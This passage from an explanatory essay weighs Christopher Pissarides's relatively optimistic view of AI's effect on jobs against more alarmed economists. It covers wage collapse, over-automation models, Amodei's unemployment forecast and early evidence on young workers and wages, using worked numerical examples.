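Pissarides told his Peking audience that pay had ranked lower than expected in the survey of 5,000 workers. They most valued honest communication, good relationships with colleagues and flexible working, according to Peking University. He therefore wants companies to be more open about their plans, give workers more say over their roles and offer flexible hours, including a four-day week where it suits them. The Centre for Economic Performance's *AI and the Future of Work* (2025) reports his view that firms which put staff wellbeing first will be best placed for the transition.

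That may be true of firms that depend on skilled and committed staff. A warehouse that can easily replace its workers has less to gain from treating them well, and may profit from monitoring them closely. Pissarides's concern about poverty wages also still matters despite the survey's ranking, since people who can't pay the rent are unlikely to put communication with managers first.

He advises students to learn some science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) but not to specialise too narrowly. In January 2024 he warned that the new IT skills "contain their own seeds of self destruction", because the people who have them are building the AI that will do their work (The Star's *Nobel Prize winner cautions on rush into STEM after rise of AI*). In the Peking lecture he said that using AI well matters more than being able to build it, just as a chef doesn't need to know how her knives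 were forged. He thinks schools should teach a broad range of skills and avoid early specialisation.

His 2025 slides nevertheless list IT, data processing and engineering among the technical skills for which demand will grow. The two claims are compatible if these fields grow quickly from a small base while most jobs remain in services. Breadth is sensible advice when nobody knows which skills will last. His claim that AI cannot touch communication and critical thinking is weaker, because language models already do a good deal of both.

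### Regulation

Pissarides also asks governments to make their rules on AI clearer, because firms that don't know what the law will allow put off investing. The delay can be rational even when the investment looks profitable. Suppose a firm can spend £100,000 on a new system that will bring in £180,000 if the rules are favourable and £40,000 if they aren't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Investing now yields an average profit of £10,000. If the firm waits until the rules are known and invests only if they are favourable, its average profit is £40,000, minus whatever it loses through the delay.

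His example is the European Union's AI Act. In his June 2026 article, Pissarides said that the EU had postponed its implementation by two years and relaxed some of the rules. The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Siemens and Philips, had requested a two-year delay in July 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The actual delay is shorter and covers only part of the law. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, which are 16 months and one year later than the original dates of 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027.

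Economists disagree about whether the Act itself or the uncertainty around it discourages investment more. When the Kent Clark Center polled European economists on the Act, Jan Eeckhout of UPF Barcelona said that delayed or haphazard regulation was worse for the technology industry than the Act. Luis Garicano expected the cost of compliance to reduce research and innovation in the areas the Act treats as harmful. Pissarides was on the panel but did not answer. His argument supports clear rules, whether strict or lenient.

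The Review is more definite about AI at work, calling for employers to involve workers systematically when they introduce new technology, and for workers to have better information and stronger protections. The EU's postponement affects this kind of rule, because the Act's high-risk category includes systems that firms use to recruit, evaluate and monitor staff. The postponement gives employers more time to prepare but delays the safeguards for workers until December 2027.

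## Where more alarmed economists disagree, and what the evidence shows

Economists who are more worried than Pissarides mostly accept his account of how earlier economies absorbed displaced workers. But they doubt that displaced workers will still find new jobs once machines can learn new work as fast as people, or that any jobs they do find will pay enough.

### Falling wages and machines that learn new work

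Anton Korinek, who helped organise the July 2026 statement on AI's economic effects, wrote one of the bleakest accounts, *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022), with Megan Juelfs. They agree with Pissarides that an economy has no fixed number of jobs. Displaced workers compete for other work, wages fall, and employers start hiring again. But they worry about how low wages might have to go.

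The cost of having a machine do a job limits what a person can charge for it. Suppose a worker earns £20 an hour, and a machine that could do the job costs £160 an hour but halves in cost every two years. For six years the machine doesn't affect the worker's pay. After eight years it costs £10 an hour, and the worker must accept £10 or move to work that machines do less well. In the past there was always such work. If machines could do everything, the limit would fall for every job, and wages could fall below what people need to live on unless the cost of living fell just as fast.

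Most wages could collapse even if machines can't do everything. Korinek and Juelfs imagine an economy in which somebody has to press the "on" switch each morning. That labour is essential, but a few people can supply all of it and everyone else's wage collapses. So Pissarides needs to show that there are many tasks only people can do, not just that some exist.

If wages did collapse, people would need income from capital or from the state. Korinek and Juelfs would let people gradually stop working, beginning with those whose jobs are least productive and least enjoyable, and pay everyone an unconditional basic income. Anyone who valued the structure or companionship of a job could keep working. Their case depends on wages collapsing, and in 2022 they thought AI was nowhere near able to do all human work.

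Daniel Susskind, an economist at Gresham College in London, gives a reason to expect that condition to be met gradually. Machines now drive, diagnose illnesses and identify birds from a glimpse, all tasks that leading economists once thought were safe from automation. Susskind (2026), in *Economics and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that those economists wrongly assumed a machine would have to copy human thinking, when machines could use other methods. He therefore starts from the assumption that machines will keep taking on more tasks, which he calls "task encroachment". In his book *A World Without Work* (2020), he applied the same idea to the tasks that growth creates. Richer customers may want new services, but machines may be better placed than people to provide them.

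### Worse jobs rather than no jobs

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics with James Robinson, are closer to Pissarides. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they argue that new technology has often enriched its owners long before it helped workers. In the early decades of British industrialisation, wages barely rose while factory hours grew longer and discipline became harsher. Workers shared in the gains only after they won more bargaining power and technology created new work for them.

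Acemoglu's research with Pascual Restrepo suggests how automation can hurt workers without making the economy much richer. Suppose a job pays £30 an hour, but the people doing it could earn only £20 elsewhere. A firm that replaces them with a machine costing £25 an hour saves £5 an hour. The workers lose £10 an hour, and the economy as a whole is £5 worse off, because a £25 machine has freed labour worth only £20. Firms have most reason to automate jobs like this, because the extra £10 in pay is part of what they save.

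Acemoglu doesn't expect jobs to collapse, though. In late 2024 he estimated that AI would be ready to take over, or heavily aid, only about 5% of jobs over the next decade, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. That estimate predates today's AI agents. He differs from Pissarides mainly over the remedy. Acemoglu and Johnson want to change which technologies companies build, while Pissarides mostly takes the technology as given and tries to prepare workers and employers for it.

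### Firms that automate too much

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that firms can automate too much even if they all foresee the harm. A firm that replaces a worker keeps all the savings in wages. The worker then spends less, but most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Each firm therefore automates more than is best for firms as a group, and in their model both owners and workers end up worse off.

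Their formula for the spending lost per automated task is

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

where w is the wage, λ the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products, and η the share of lost wages that new jobs or benefits replace. Suppose a task costs £100 in wages and £30 with AI. If η is 30% and λ is 50%, automating it saves £70 and destroys £35 of spending. With ten equal firms, the one that automates bears only £3.50 of that loss.

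If the cost of integrating AI rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to £100 for the hardest, each firm automates tasks until that cost reaches £66.50. The firms would be best off as a group if they all stopped at £35.

| Policy | Tasks that firms automate | Tasks that would maximise joint profit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Universal basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| Retraining that raises η to 60% | 68% | 50% |
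| Tax of £31.50 per automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income raises a firm's sales by the same amount whether or not the firm automates, so it doesn't change the decision to automate. It still supports people's living standards, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say their result doesn't cover every design. Retraining narrows the gap but closes it only if displaced workers recover all their lost income. The tax closes the gap by charging each firm for the sales that other firms lose when it automates.

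The conclusion depends heavily on η. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 100%, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. Korinek and Juelfs argue that an economy can keep up demand without wages, because investment, profits and benefits can also pay for spending. The model gives reasonable grounds for thinking that firms may automate too much, but it doesn't measure by how much. A government would also have to define and count automated tasks before it could tax them.

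### Amodei's forecast and the unemployment figures

The best-known warning comes from outside economics. In spring 2025, Transformer reports, Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and that unemployment could reach 10–20% within one to five years. Goldman Sachs expected unemployment to rise by about half a percentage point while workers adjusted. As head of Anthropic, Amodei sees new AI systems early, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing they are powerful.

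His forecast requires much longer job searches, not just a wave of layoffs. In the example economy above, where 1.5% of workers lose their jobs each month, the average job search would have to lengthen from 3.5 months to more than 7 for unemployment to reach 10%, and to almost 17 for it to reach 20%.

Nothing like that has happened so far. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The rate was 2.4% among people with at least a bachelor's degree, many of whom do the office work most exposed to AI. British unemployment was 4.6% in the three months to September, according to Boursorama's *Royaume-Uni* (2026).

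The American figure looks better than it is, because unemployment fell only as a result of the labour force shrinking by about a million. The number of people in work fell slightly over the year. If the same share of adults had stayed in the labour force and the extra people had all been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 5%, still far below Amodei's range. The smaller labour force isn't good evidence of hidden job losses from AI, since retirement may explain some of the departures and the participation rate has changed little since January.

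These figures are evidence against the claim that today's AI is already causing mass unemployment, but they don't show what more capable systems would do. The machine that starts at £160 an hour still costs £40 after four years, so the £20 worker's job is safe at that point. Employment figures up to then would look the same whether the machine's cost was about to fall to £10 or had stopped falling for good. They can also fail to reveal a similar threshold in jobs made up of many tasks, because a firm may need the worker until AI can do the last important task.

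To judge the threat, economists need to track employment as well as what AI can do unaided and how much it costs. A warning also needs a deadline, or evidence can never count against it. Amodei's deadline is 2030, while Korinek and Juelfs set none for their argument.

### Whether people will keep the new tasks

Pissarides's most direct reply to Susskind is his remark in March 2026 that AI "cannot do things on its own". Taken literally, this is no longer true, because a coding agent can plan a change to a program, write it, test it and correct its own mistakes. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. They also report that Devin, a coding agent used at Goldman Sachs and Infosys, lets one senior engineer do the work of a team of five.

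He may have meant that a person still has to choose the goal and answer for the result. That claim is easier to defend, but the need for a person protects fewer jobs than it seems to. If one engineer with an AI agent can do the work of five, the other four, like the bank tellers, keep their jobs only if the firm finds more work for them.

Radiology is a better example for his side. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five or perhaps ten years. American regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet the country is short of radiologists, according to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* Besides reading scans, radiologists check patients' histories, judge urgency and sign off reports, and an ageing population needs more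 scans. The case shows that a forecast can fail badly when it assumes that AI able to do one task can replace a whole occupation. It is weaker evidence about agents that can do several of those tasks in sequence.

His other reply is that customers will want some services from people however good machines become. Korinek and Juelfs call such work "nostalgic jobs" and accept that it could keep wages up. But customers would have to tell the person from the machine, still prefer the person when the machine was better and cheaper, and have enough income to pay. Pissarides has a good case that people would still prefer a person in care and hospitality, where human company is part of what they are buying. The income condition is harder for him to meet, because many customers earn their living from office work that AI could also take over.

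### Whether AI spreads faster than workers can move

Pissarides responds to fears of a sudden shock by arguing that firms adopt technology slowly. People have taken up generative AI faster than they took up personal computers or the internet, according to the Chicago Booth Review, though using a chatbot is very different from reorganising a firm. A few firms are moving quickly. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary, but his explanation is weak evidence of what caused the layoffs.

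The most detailed evidence of harm concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in the less exposed ones. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, and it was concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to help with them.

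A 19% gap could arise without any of these young people being out of work. Suppose each group starts with 100 workers, and 10 people who would have entered exposed occupations take jobs in the other group instead. The groups then number 90 and 110, a gap of 18%, and nobody is unemployed. Pissarides expects this kind of transition, although some of the 10 may have ended up in worse jobs.

It is also unclear how much of the gap AI caused. The gap remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or adjust for interest rates and remote work, but it shrinks when they adjust for education, and part of it predates generative AI. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues present their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect.

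Other American studies are more reassuring. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's household survey and found no jump in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared either with earlier summers or with the change among older graduates and young people without degrees. Adding graduates who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed raised the rate by nearly two percentage points, but there was still no significant increase that summer. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews work by Iscenko and Millet, who found that adverts for junior and senior roles in highly exposed occupations began falling in spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and fell roughly in parallel.

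The studies can all be right, because they measure different things. Fewer young people may be entering exposed occupations while most of them find something else to do. The evidence supports Pissarides on unemployment so far, and it supports his critics' concern about people starting their careers.

### Whether there will be enough jobs at acceptable wages

Pissarides expects many of the new jobs to be in care and hospitality. American health care fits his forecast well, having added an average of 30,000 jobs a month in the year to October 2026, nearly half of the total monthly increase of 67,000. In Britain, however, Vigar (2026) reports in *Labour Market Briefing* that retail and hospitality together lost 140,000 jobs over the past year, and that small businesses face higher recruitment costs. AI may not have caused those losses, but they show that a sector can shrink even if machines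 are poor at its work. Many young people get their first job in retail or hospitality.

The evidence on wages is mixed. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 American occupations from 2015 to 2025, using records of how people use Claude. They found that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in highly exposed occupations after 2023, but they detected no effect on employment. The fall was largest among service workers and the lowest paid, while top earners saw no significant change.

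Acemoglu and Johnson fear this outcome, in which jobs survive but pay less. However, the study comes from Apollo, an investment firm, and pay at the bottom of the American labour market had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so a return to normal wage growth could look like an effect of AI. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) also links exposure to slower wage growth and finds no significant link with employment. But wages in exposed occupations were already growing more slowly in 2015–2019, before generative AI existed. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, by contrast, found that firms were adjusting through employment rather than base pay. Because these results are inconsistent, nobody can yet say with much confidence that AI is lowering wages.

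A minimum wage, one of Pissarides's remedies for low pay, would help with the problem Acemoglu and Johnson describe. It would do much less in the scenario Korinek and Juelfs describe, because setting it above the cost of the machine would only speed up the worker's replacement. A basic income would then make more sense. Pissarides has not answered their argument directly, but his doubts about productivity suggest a reply. If machines were about to do nearly all work more cheaply, output per worker should be starting to rise sharply, but he does not expect that.

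### Whether training is enough

Pissarides relies on training more than any other policy, and critics object partly that it may be too slow. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that AI could end up "chasing everyone who's chasing jobs", by learning new skills faster than displaced workers can. A worker who spent a year retraining would then find the next job under threat too. Pissarides's answer is that workers should learn a broad range of skills, which helps if AI advances unevenly and some work stays beyond its abilities for years, but doesn't help much if AI gets better at everything at once.

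Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas object that training workers leaves firms' incentive to automate too much in place. A reply follows from Pissarides's theory, though he hasn't made it. The share of income that displaced workers recover, η, depends partly on how fast they find work and how well the new job suits them. Better matching would therefore raise η and reduce the problem, and it might be easier to introduce than a tax on automated tasks, which are hard to define. The tax could also pay for the training.

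Trainees also need vacancies to fill, and Britain has fewer of them. If a lack of skills were the main problem, the Beveridge curve would shift outward, with more unfilled jobs at a given level of unemployment. But Vigar reports that vacancies are still falling, while unemployment has edged down. About a million young people are not in work, education or training, and three-quarters of them get little help because they don't receive unemployment-related benefits. The Milburn Review, which reported on young people and work in November 2026, proposed a new local service and a guarantee of education, training or work. It estimated that its reforms, even if carried out in full, would probably cut this group's share of young people only to about 6.8% by 2036, above its 5% target.
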